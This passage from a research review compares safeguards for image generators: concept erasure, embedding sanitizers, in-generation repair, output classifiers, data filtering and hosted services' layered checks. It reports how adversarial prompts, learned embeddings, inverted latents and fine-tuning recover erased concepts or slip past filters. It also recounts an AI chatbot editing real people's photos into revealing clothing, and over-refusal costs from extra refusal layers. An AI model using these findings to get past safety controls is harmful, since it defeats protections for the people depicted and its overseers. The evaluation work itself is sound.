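Both the signal and the features used to write it come from the original model. Shi and colleagues say the recovered pictures could mean that the edit only weakened the concept, that the signal bypassed the part of the model the edit had changed, or that the edited model built the concept from information in the signal.

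One of their checks shows that the third possibility is real. They added the cat signal to a model with cats erased while prompting it for dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 without the signal and 3 with a random one, and half of the dogs disappeared. The signal can therefore introduce a cat that the prompt didn't request, as well as unblock a request for one. With prompts for trucks, it produced cats in only 5 of 40 pictures, so its effect is stronger when the model is already drawing a similar animal.

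The objection about supplied information applies here too, and the same evidence is missing, namely a comparison with a model that never learned the concept. A study of image classifiers shows how much this baseline can matter. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) froze the inner layers of a network that sorts pictures into ten classes and trained a simple linear readout to find a "forgotten" class in their activations. The readout was right 98.2% of the time for the original network and 45.1% for a network retrained without the class. Guessing would give only 10%, but features learned from other classes help to pick out the missing one. Without that baseline, a reader might conclude that an edited network scoring 45% had kept a good deal of the class, when it had done no better than a network that had never seen it.

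Several of the unlearning methods in that study stayed well above the baseline even though the network's final answers never named the class. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined the weights directly and also found that supposedly erased knowledge persisted. Fine-tuning on other data tended to restore its original encoding. These networks are much simpler than an image generator. The results make it plausible that edits leave knowledge behind, but they can't show how much of a cat in Shi and colleagues' pictures came from the edited model.

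### ESD-x and ESD-u in both studies

Both studies include the two versions of ESD, so their results can be compared on placement. The table gives SAE-Audit's recovery rates for each rule. Recovery rates for the other five concepts, three of which are styles, never exceeded 12% for either version.

| Concept | ESD-x, consistency rule | ESD-u, consistency rule | ESD-x, size rule | ESD-u, size rule |
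|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 53% | 10% | 74% | 6% |
| Bicycle | 18% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Truck | 83% | 12% | 96% | 79% |
| Fire hydrant | 69% | 0% | 55% | 18% |
| Seurat's style | 0% | 0% | 94% | 55% |
| Stormtrooper | 22% | 0% | 78% | 50% |
| Spider-Man | 24% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Nudity | 47% | 8% | 71% | 48% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 3% | 46% | 28% |

ESD-u never has a higher rate than ESD-x for the same concept and rule. This and the halved rate under learned embeddings are fairly good evidence that an edit outside cross-attention is harder to undo than one confined to it. ESD-u's advantage is large for learned embeddings and for SAE-Audit's consistency rule, moderate for pictures completed after 10 steps, and only three percentage points for added noise.

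At least one result goes in the other direction. When Shi and colleagues tried learned embeddings for nudity, the concept returned in 40% of 25 pictures with ESD-u and 24% of 17 pictures with ESD-x. With so few pictures, the difference could be chance, but nudity is the concept on which developers would most like a dependable answer.

The two versions differ in how much of the U-Net they change as well as where. In the models that Shi and colleagues examined, ESD-x had changed 64 modules and ESD-u had changed 218, so some of ESD-u's advantage may come from changing more of the network. This could also affect the SAE-Audit results, because the added signal has to pass through the later layers. If ESD-u altered many of those layers, they may no longer respond to the original model's signal in the usual way, and the recovery rate would fall even if the model had retained just as much.

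The training objective seems to matter at least as much as the location of the edit. ESD-u and gradient ascent both change the denoiser beyond the layers that read text, yet learned embeddings recovered the object in 31.8% of pictures after ESD-u and 0.6% after gradient ascent. ESD-u trains the model to respond differently to a prompt, while gradient ascent trains it to fail on pictures of the concept. Moving an edit deeper into the denoiser will probably give only partial protection if the concept is still defined by its name alone.

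Neither study includes an encoder edit in its main experiments, so the results can't rank such edits against ESD-u.

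## Controls placed in the denoiser, at the output and in the training data

Developers can define a concept with pictures instead of its name, correct an image while it forms, check the finished image, or keep the concept out of the training data. In principle, these approaches cover more inputs than a text-path control. But most studies that compare them use only text prompts, so the case for wider coverage is usually based on a control's design rather than on tests with other inputs.

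### SafeGen's edit to self-attention

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeGen*, edited the U-Net's self-attention layers, in which each position in the image exchanges information with all the others. The queries, keys and values all come from the image:

Q = W_Q·φ(z_t), K = W_K·φ(z_t), V = W_V·φ(z_t)

Text affects these layers only through what it has already done to the image.

The training data was 100 sets of three pictures: a nude picture, the same picture with the body covered by a mosaic, and an ordinary picture of people. The prompt was always empty. For the nude picture, the target was the noise added to it plus the difference between the nude and mosaic latents, so a model that removes the predicted noise ends up at the mosaic. For the ordinary picture, the target was only the added noise, as usual.

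It isn't obvious why training with an empty prompt should affect images made with other prompts, because guidance subtracts the empty-prompt prediction. If the edit shifts both predictions by the same amount Δ, the guided prediction shifts by

(1 + w)·Δ − w·Δ = Δ

If only the empty-prompt prediction shifted, guidance would multiply the change by −w and push the image away from the mosaic. SafeGen therefore depends on both predictions using the same self-attention weights, but nothing in the training ensures that the two shifts are equal.

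SafeGen should have some effect on images made with learned embeddings, image prompts or inverted latents, because all three affect the image through the denoiser, which contains the layers SafeGen edits. Li and colleagues tested only prompts, and reported that SafeGen removed 99.4% of sexual content. The edit is in the weights, so a user can't switch it off in the surrounding code, but anyone can still download the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

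SafeGen covers only nudity, and it deliberately damages the image with mosaics. Like the cross-attention edits that *SafeRoPE* (2026) discusses, it is also hard to transfer to newer models, because they use joint attention, which has no separate image-only layers.

### Eleven safeguards on the same prompts

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, compared eleven safeguards with their own, the Embedding Sanitizer. This is a text-path control that sits between the encoder and the denoiser. For each token vector c, a small network estimates a harmful part h and a score s between 0 and 1, then subtracts

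ĉ = c − α·s·h

where α sets the overall strength. The table shows how far six of the twelve controls reduced the number of nudity detections on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Control | I2P, sexual prompts | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | Average of the three adversarial sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Sanitizer | 90.21% | 90.88% | 99.14% | 85.16% | 91.73% |
| Output checker | 65.28% | 64.37% | 96.77% | 65.88% | 75.67% |
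| SafeGen | 43.76% | 44.23% | 81.23% | 94.53% | 73.33% |
| ESD | 72.70% | 70.57% | 31.89% | 76.01% | 59.49% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, filtered data | 33.98% | 25.13% | 30.34% | 70.25% | 41.91% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 45.25% | 49.05% | 3.89% | 9.78% | 20.91% |

On average, the output checker and SafeGen were the strongest of the eleven other safeguards against adversarial prompts. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because neither depends on the wording of the prompt. But their performance varied widely between prompt sets. The output checker beat ESD only on Ring-A-Bell, and SafeGen removed less than half of the detected nudity on I2P and SneakyPrompt, where ESD removed more than 70%.

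The detector also affects the output checker's score. Qiu and colleagues set NudeNet's confidence threshold to zero, so even very uncertain detections counted. The score therefore shows how often the checker's results matched NudeNet's at an unusually strict setting, and a person might judge some of the images it supposedly missed to be harmless.

A text-path control did best overall, as one might expect in a text-only test. Adding a denoiser edit improved the result further. ESD raised the average to 97.7% but lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 31.00 to 28.85. SafeGen raised the average to only 93.0% but left the CLIP score almost unchanged.

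Users of an open model can disable the Embedding Sanitizer, so Qiu and colleagues also trained a text encoder to imitate it. The encoder's average was 81.21%. This puts the protection into the weights, but a user can still replace the encoder.

### Repairs to the developing picture

Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, corrected the image during generation and left the base model's weights unchanged. At chosen steps, GuardPaint decodes the latent into a picture. An auditor, which is a classifier trained on safe, nude and violent pictures, marks any unsafe region. A second image model then proposes five ways to redraw that region, and GuardPaint gives each proposal a score:

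u_i = max(S_i − S_0 − 0.01, 0) · 1[P_i ≥ τ_P] · 1[F_i ≥ τ_F] · B_i

S_i is the auditor's safety score for proposal i, and S_0 is its score for the unrepaired picture. P_i measures visual quality, F_i measures fit to the prompt, and B_i is the auditor's confidence that the repair suppressed the unsafe content. Each bracket equals 1 if the proposal meets the threshold and 0 otherwise. GuardPaint inserts the highest-scoring proposal into the latent, and generation continues.

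If every proposal scores zero, GuardPaint keeps the flagged picture. This rule protects image quality, but it can let unsafe content through. The requirement to fit the prompt makes this more likely, because a safe repair of an explicit request fits the request less well. A service could instead withhold the picture, which would make GuardPaint partly an output filter.

The auditor detected 78% of nude pictures and 89% of violent ones in its own test set. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GuardPaint lowered the success rate of SneakyPrompt attacks from 7.00% to 1.79%, but on FLUX.1 [dev] the rate fell only from 8.25% to 6.99%. On SDXL, the rate for MMA fell only from 5.25% to 3.92%, although the paper describes this as a reduction to near zero. Dhoot and colleagues took the rates without GuardPaint from an existing benchmark, so the smaller differences may be due to test conditions.

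Repairing an audited step with five proposals typically adds 7 to 8 seconds for U-Net models and about 20 seconds for FLUX.1 [dev]. With the recommended two audits, repairs at both steps would add about 15 seconds for U-Net models and 40 seconds for FLUX.1 [dev]. A harmless picture needs only the auditor's check.

Because the auditor examines the picture, it should also detect nudity that came from a reference image or an adapter. Unlike IRECE, it doesn't need cross-attention maps to find the concept. But the tests used only prompts, and Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the auditor could try to deceive it. Anyone who downloads the model can also run it without GuardPaint.

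### SafePatch, an added safety module

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, argue that editing a model's weights damages harmless content because the model stores safe and unsafe concepts together. Their method, SafePatch, freezes the model and adds a correction to its noise prediction:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, c) + S_φ(z_t, c, s)

The module S_φ starts as a copy of the U-Net's encoder. It takes as input the latent z_t, the prompt embedding c and a safety instruction s, such as one to add clothes to a person. Layers that initially output zero connect it to the denoiser, so it has no effect until training changes them. For training, Meng and colleagues paired unsafe prompts with safe pictures that kept the rest of the request. They also used harmless prompts and pictures to teach the module not to correct safe requests.

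The table shows the share of images that NudeNet or Q16, a broader classifier of inappropriate images, classified as unsafe. The Ring-A-Bell figures are for its nudity prompts.

| Control | I2P, sexual | I2P, violence | I2P, all categories | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 32% | 27% | 55% | 81% |
| Output checker | 8% | 28% | 21% | not tested | not tested |
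| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 15% | 27% | 24% | not tested | not tested |
| ESD | 10% | 26% | 20% | 36% | 21% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 10% | 14% | 12% | 3% | 82% |
| SafeGen | 7% | 13% | 11% | 57% | 24% |
| SafePatch | 5% | 8% | 7% | 9% | 6% |

SafePatch has the lowest rate everywhere except on SneakyPrompt, where Safe Latent Diffusion does better. A manual check found no unsafe pictures among SafePatch's SneakyPrompt results, but the paper reports no such check for the other controls.

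SafeGen's results on SneakyPrompt vary widely across studies. It had no benefit here, removed 44% of detections in the test by Qiu and colleagues, and removed at least 95% in the SafeText comparison. Differences in prompts, detectors and scores probably explain some of the gap, as they may for ESD.

SafePatch preserved ordinary images well, with an FID of 24.90 compared with 25.22 for the original model. Its main drawback is extra computation, which Meng and colleagues acknowledge but don't measure. Developers also have to train a separate module for each base model, and a user who has the weights can omit the added term.

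The module was trained on noisy latents made from safe pictures, so the only sign of unsafe content was in the prompt. Although the module reads the latent, this training gives little reason to think it can correct content that didn't come from text. It is an open question whether it would recognise nudity in an inverted latent or a reference picture.

### InGuard's combined checks

A conventional service checks the prompt before generation and the image afterwards. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) moves both checks inside the generation process. A small classifier grades each prompt as benign, risky or unsafe, using the embeddings the model's text encoder already computed. InGuard refuses unsafe prompts and alters the embeddings of risky ones. About halfway through generation, another classifier examines a prediction of the finished latent and can stop the process.

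The prediction uses a property of the training method in many current models. If t runs from 0 for noise to 1 for the finished picture, the training latent is

z_t = t·z_1 + (1 − t)·z_0

and the denoiser learns the direction v = z_1 − z_0. Rearranging gives an estimate of the finished latent:

ẑ_1 = z_t + (1 − t)·v

The denoiser already computes v at each step, so the estimate needs no extra denoising. The estimate is approximate because v is a prediction, but the classifier's average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was within 1.71 percentage points of the score for a classifier applied to finished images.

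Wang and colleagues compared InGuard with a conventional combination of a prompt classifier and an image classifier on 10,000 prompts. "Disturbed" is the share of harmless requests for which a control refused the request or changed the meaning of the images.

| Model | Safe, no control | Safe, conventional | Safe, InGuard | Disturbed, conventional | Disturbed, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 50.97% | 98.18% | 98.23% | 9.93% | 2.63% |
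| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.66% | 98.76% | 98.78% | 10.63% | 4.52% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.26% | 97.90% | 97.90% | 9.33% | 3.51% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 56.72% | 97.02% | 98.59% | 10.05% | 2.81% |
| InternVL-U | 48.24% | 97.86% | 98.15% | 9.45% | 3.14% |

InGuard is about as safe as the conventional checks, so its benefit is that it disturbs fewer harmless requests. This matters because unsafe requests make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of the benchmark. If 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe, then at the rates for Z-Image-Turbo, the conventional checks would disturb about 980 harmless requests and InGuard about 260. Both numbers would probably be lower in practice, because the benchmark includes harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones.

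The comparison somewhat favours InGuard. Wang and colleagues chose InGuard's refusal thresholds separately for each model but used the same thresholds for the conventional prompt classifier throughout, so some of the reduction in disturbed requests may come from the thresholds. Refusals count as safe and matter a great deal here, because altering the embeddings made only 30% to 68% of the unsafe images safe. The same process also produced the classifiers' training prompts and the test prompts, and the main comparison doesn't include prompts designed to evade the classifiers.

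Stopping at the chosen step skips 50% to 56% of the denoising steps for a blocked request. The latent classifier should catch some content from reference images, learned embeddings or adapters, but Wang and colleagues tested it only with text. As with GuardPaint, a user who runs the model can remove InGuard.

### Output classifiers

An output classifier works on the pixels of the generated image, so in principle it covers every type of input. It can still be less accurate for one type of input if that type tends to produce images in a style the classifier handles badly.

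The checker released with Stable Diffusion compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of 17 explicit concepts and returns a black image if any similarity is too high. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, the checker lowered the rate for sexual prompts from 23% to 8%, but it lowered the rate for violent prompts only from 32% to 28%. A classifier protects only against the categories its developer included. The conventional checks in the InGuard study reached 97% to 99% safety partly because their image classifier had been trained on the same categories as the test.

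A filter on the output can reject harmless pictures. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.28 to 30.21 with the Stable Diffusion checker, probably because it blacked out some harmless pictures. The service must also generate the whole image before it can reject it. Qi and colleagues add that a black image is a poor response to someone who only worded a request carelessly. Li and colleagues note that users can delete such a filter from the code of an open model.

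### Filtering the training data

A model trained without a concept learns no association that a later edit would have to suppress. The comparisons above use Stable Diffusion 2.1 to represent this approach, but it differs from version 1.4 in more than its training data. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the training data by training the same model on sets of about 8 million images that differed in the share of unsafe pictures. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from unsafe or adversarial prompts.

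| Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts | Unsafe outputs, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% (original data) | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Filtering helped only with adversarial prompts. Friedrich and colleagues say that it reduces the adversarial risk by about 35% compared with the set containing 5% unsafe images, and by about 20% compared with the original data.

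The share of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 1 million instead of 8 million, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

Filter errors explain little of the 16.6% that remained. Removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged lowered the rate only to 13.6%. Training on filtered photographs and other real web images, instead of AI-generated ones, raised it to 23.1%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model assembles unsafe scenes from individually harmless parts, but they inferred this by ruling out other explanations and didn't observe it directly. The measured rate for the filtered model also depended on the classifier, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3%.

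The results by category fit the explanation. Generated nudity and other sexual content rose closely with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm content showed no clear relationship to it. A model needs examples to draw a nude body accurately, but it can assemble a humiliating scene from ordinary people and objects. Filtering training data is therefore more promising for content with a distinctive appearance.

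The text encoder also made a difference. The filtered model's rate was 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to weaken unsafe associations, compared with 20.6% for the original data and encoder. Every test used prompts, so SafeCLIP's contribution may not extend to inputs that bypass the encoder.

Later training can undo much of the benefit of filtering the training data. After Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered model on attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe, its rate of unsafe images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest the model simply became better at drawing realistic images, including the unsafe ones that prompts requested. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) concludes that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones, because fine-tuning can introduce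 the missing concept.

Filtering takes little extra work if a developer does it before the first training run. Afterwards, the developer has to retrain the model from scratch, which Li and colleagues estimate would take up to 200,000 hours for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The effect on quality is less settled. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss, with an FID of 28.1 for the filtered model and 27.9 for the original. *Pristine Models* (2026) argues that filtering discards useful visual information. It proposes training on all the data with a method meant to store unsafe knowledge in a component that the developer can remove. Both could be right if the loss depends on what a developer filters, since removing all pictures of celebrities or weapons could discard much more than removing 1.2% of a dataset.

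### Coverage by placement

In the table below, "measured" means at least one study tested the input against a control in that position. "Inferred" means the control's design or a related experiment suggests a result, and "untested" means neither suggests a clear result. The ratings are approximate because the studies used different models and detectors. The last column assumes the control stays switched on.

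| Placement | Text prompts | Learned embeddings | Inverted latents | Image prompts | Adapters, fine-tuning or a replaced encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder edit | Measured: strong | Measured: partial | Measured: weak | Measured: weak | Inferred: none once the original encoder is back |
| Projection edit | Measured: partial | Measured: weak | Measured: weak | Inferred: weak | Measured: mixed |
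| Denoiser edit trained on the concept's name | Measured: partial | Measured: mixed | Measured: weak | Measured: partial | Measured: mostly weak |
| SafeGen's self-attention edit | Measured: mixed | Inferred: partial | Untested | Inferred: partial | Inferred: weak |
| Correction during generation | Measured: partial | Untested | Measured: partial | Measured: partial | Measured: weak to partial |
| Added module (SafePatch) | Measured: strong | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
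| Embedding and latent checks (InGuard) | Measured: strong | Inferred: partial | Inferred: partial | Inferred: partial | Inferred: partial |
| Output classifier | Measured: partial to strong | Inferred: similar to text | Inferred: similar to text | Inferred: similar to text | Inferred: similar to text |
| Filtered training data | Measured: partial | Measured on handwritten digits only: partial | Inferred: weak | Untested | Measured: weak |

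## Evidence from hosted services and downloadable models

Most of the tests so far examined one safeguard at a time, on a model whose parts the researchers could access. A company that hosts an image generator can combine several safeguards and decide which inputs to accept. Its measurements show how well the combination works but rarely how much each safeguard contributes.

### OpenAI's checks on prompts and pictures

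OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safety checks before and after an image is generated. Before a request reaches the image generator, a language model checks whether it breaks OpenAI's rules. A second model, which processes both text and pictures, then checks everything sent to the generator. It examines uploaded pictures both alone and together with the prompt, to catch edits that are harmful only in combination. The second model also checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

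None of these checks relies on an edited text encoder. The card mentions only text and images as inputs, so an attacker has no obvious way to submit the learned embeddings and inverted latents that defeated many laboratory controls.

The monitor must also handle text inside images. To test whether the generator could help with biological or cyber attacks, OpenAI had it draw images containing its reasoning and a final answer, then graded the answer. The models stayed below the company's "High" risk thresholds, but as a precaution the monitor blocks dangerous biological content in both uploads and results, which a filter on the typed prompt alone would miss.

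OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. The table gives the outcomes for Sunburst, one of the model's two versions. For Flare, the other version, and the older Images 2.0, it gives the share of prompts for which each showed a forbidden image.

| Category | Sunburst: safe picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: forbidden picture shown | Flare: shown | Images 2.0: shown |
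|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
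| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Other wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Everything else | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

For sexual content, almost all the protection came from blocking. Only about a tenth of those prompts led to a safe picture, compared with more than four fifths for hate or violence. Some of the hate and violence prompts may have failed to produce what their writers intended, so the difference does not show that the model's weights are safer for those subjects.

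Sunburst's blocking was weaker in one category than its low overall rate suggests. Excluding prompts that produced safe pictures, Sunburst showed a forbidden picture for 0.6% of sexual prompts and 22% of prompts about other wrongdoing. Blocking appears to be much better developed for nudity, as it was in EditSafetyBench.

Some of these percentages are based on very few images. The sexual content results come from 193 prompts, on which Sunburst showed one forbidden picture, Flare two and Images 2.0 four. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. The extremism results come from only 39 prompts, so even an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 9%. OpenAI reports that no model's rate of showing forbidden pictures differed significantly from that of Images 2.0, and that its automatic labels may contain errors.

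The test provides little information about uploaded pictures. The card groups image-based requests in the last row with religious figures, jailbreak attempts and compromising depictions of real people, so the 1.64% for that row isn't a failure rate for image inputs alone. The prompts were also fixed in advance, and the experiments by Mansi and colleagues showed how far measured leakage can rise when someone keeps searching.

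A small failure rate can matter on a very large service. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which announced the next version on 4 November, people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. Suppose one request in 100,000 resembled the test prompts and each request produced one image. At Sunburst's rate, users would receive about 440 forbidden pictures a week. The real number could be far higher or lower, because the share of such requests isn't public. The rates above describe the predecessor of Images 2.6, which has its own system card, listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

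### What one more layer adds

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) measures the effect of adding a safety layer to an earlier system, the image generator built into GPT-4o, which could also transform uploaded pictures. Testers tried by hand to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI then turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test.

OpenAI (2025) found that the system avoided forbidden output in 95.5% of cases when it checked the prompt and the finished image, and in 97.1% when the chat model could also refuse requests. But with the chat model's refusals added, the share of acceptable requests that the system did not refuse fell from 94.1% to 85.6%.

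| Safeguards | Forbidden output | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output blocking | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| The same, plus refusals by the chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |

The extra layer removed about a third of the remaining failures but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. That is a poor trade-off if most users are harmless. However, the test conversations came from people trying to break the system, so ordinary users would probably get fewer refusals.

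The comparison still doesn't show how much the prompt check and the output check each contributed, because both were active in every configuration. The totals would look the same if the output check had caught nearly everything by itself. To measure each check's contribution, OpenAI would have to switch them off in turn and report results separately for typed requests and uploaded pictures. The 2025 figures also aren't directly comparable with those for Images 2.5, because the test sets and the safeguards changed.

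### Google's safeguards and an outside comparison

Google's accounts are more general. For *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, Google DeepMind describes safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output. On its page for the same model, under the product name Nano Banana 2, the company says it filters and labels the training data to reduce harmful content. It also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies a picture as AI-generated. The watermark may help someone trace a harmful picture, but it doesn't prevent the model from making one.

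Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes a model that also edits video. The company uses what it calls "advanced production filters" and has restricted the model's ability to change what people say in a video while it studies how to offer this safely. Withholding a feature is a blunt control, but users can't bypass it by rewording their prompts, as they may be able to with an edit to the text path.

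These descriptions are too general to compare with OpenAI's checks for each type of input. EditSafetyBench is more informative about differences between inputs. It found that an older Gemini model was much more sensitive to instructions than to pictures.

Outside tests can also give some idea of how a service's safeguards work. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compared Google's Nano Banana Pro with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on T2ISafety, a benchmark of text prompts. Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time and Seedream 40%, and both did badly on violence and disturbing content. The test used different prompts and a different definition of "unsafe" from OpenAI's, so these rates don't contradict OpenAI's figure of about 1% for forbidden pictures.

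XSafeAI found that Nano Banana Pro tended to soften the prompt and draw a milder picture, while Seedream either blocked a request or, when its filters missed it, often produced a highly toxic image. This suggests that Seedream relies heavily on its filters and that the model behind them does little to moderate the result. That is a guess, because testers can see the picture but not the steps that led to it.

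Softening a prompt is also a control on the text input. It can turn a request for a bloody scene into a request for a tense one, but it does not remove blood that is already in an uploaded photograph.

### Failures in public use

Layered safeguards have failed at both OpenAI and Google. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* describes one failure at OpenAI, and gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reports that researchers got newer models from both companies to produce nudity.

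Such reports are good evidence that a complete service let something through, but weak evidence about its individual parts. In a system built like OpenAI's, a forbidden picture reaches the user only if the check on the request, the monitor on the inputs and the monitor on the output all fail to stop it. An outsider can't tell whether one weakness defeated all three or each failed for its own reason. A few successful attempts also don't give a failure rate unless the testers publish how many times they tried.

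Photographs of real people are a harder case. In early 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, altered photographs of real people, including to show them in revealing clothing without their consent. In such an edit, the uploaded photograph can be an ordinary portrait and the instruction a request for different clothes. A nudity classifier may also accept the result, because revealing clothing such as a swimsuit isn't nudity. The harm depends on who is in the picture and whether they agreed, and neither erasing a concept from the model nor checking for explicit pixels takes either into account.

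The episode shows that a photo-editing feature can be misused in public, but not which internal control failed. A check may have missed the edits, no check may have covered them, or the rules being enforced may have allowed them. Since 2 December 2026, European Union law has prohibited providers from offering "nudification" apps.

### What is left after a download

The filtering of training data is the only safeguard on OpenAI's card that would carry over if the company released the weights. A developer of a downloadable model, such as Black Forest Labs with FLUX.2 [dev], can also set licence conditions, for example that users keep a safety filter running. These conditions may influence a business with customers and a reputation, but an anonymous user can ignore them.

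Hosting also lets a company fix its mistakes. OpenAI says it has continued to improve its classifiers since launching GPT-4o's image generator, and it can suspend accounts after repeated misuse. A change to the monitor applies to every later request to the service. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using and sharing the old one.

Use of downloaded models is harder to measure than use of hosted ones. A host can count requests, refusals and forbidden pictures, while the developer of a downloaded model sees none of them. Data from public hubs, where people share adapters, can partly fill this gap. The number of adapters made to depict real people can indicate supply, and their download counts can indicate demand. But one download may lead to thousands of pictures or to none, and we can't tell from an adapter's popularity whether it overcame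 a safeguard or supplied a face the base model had never learned.
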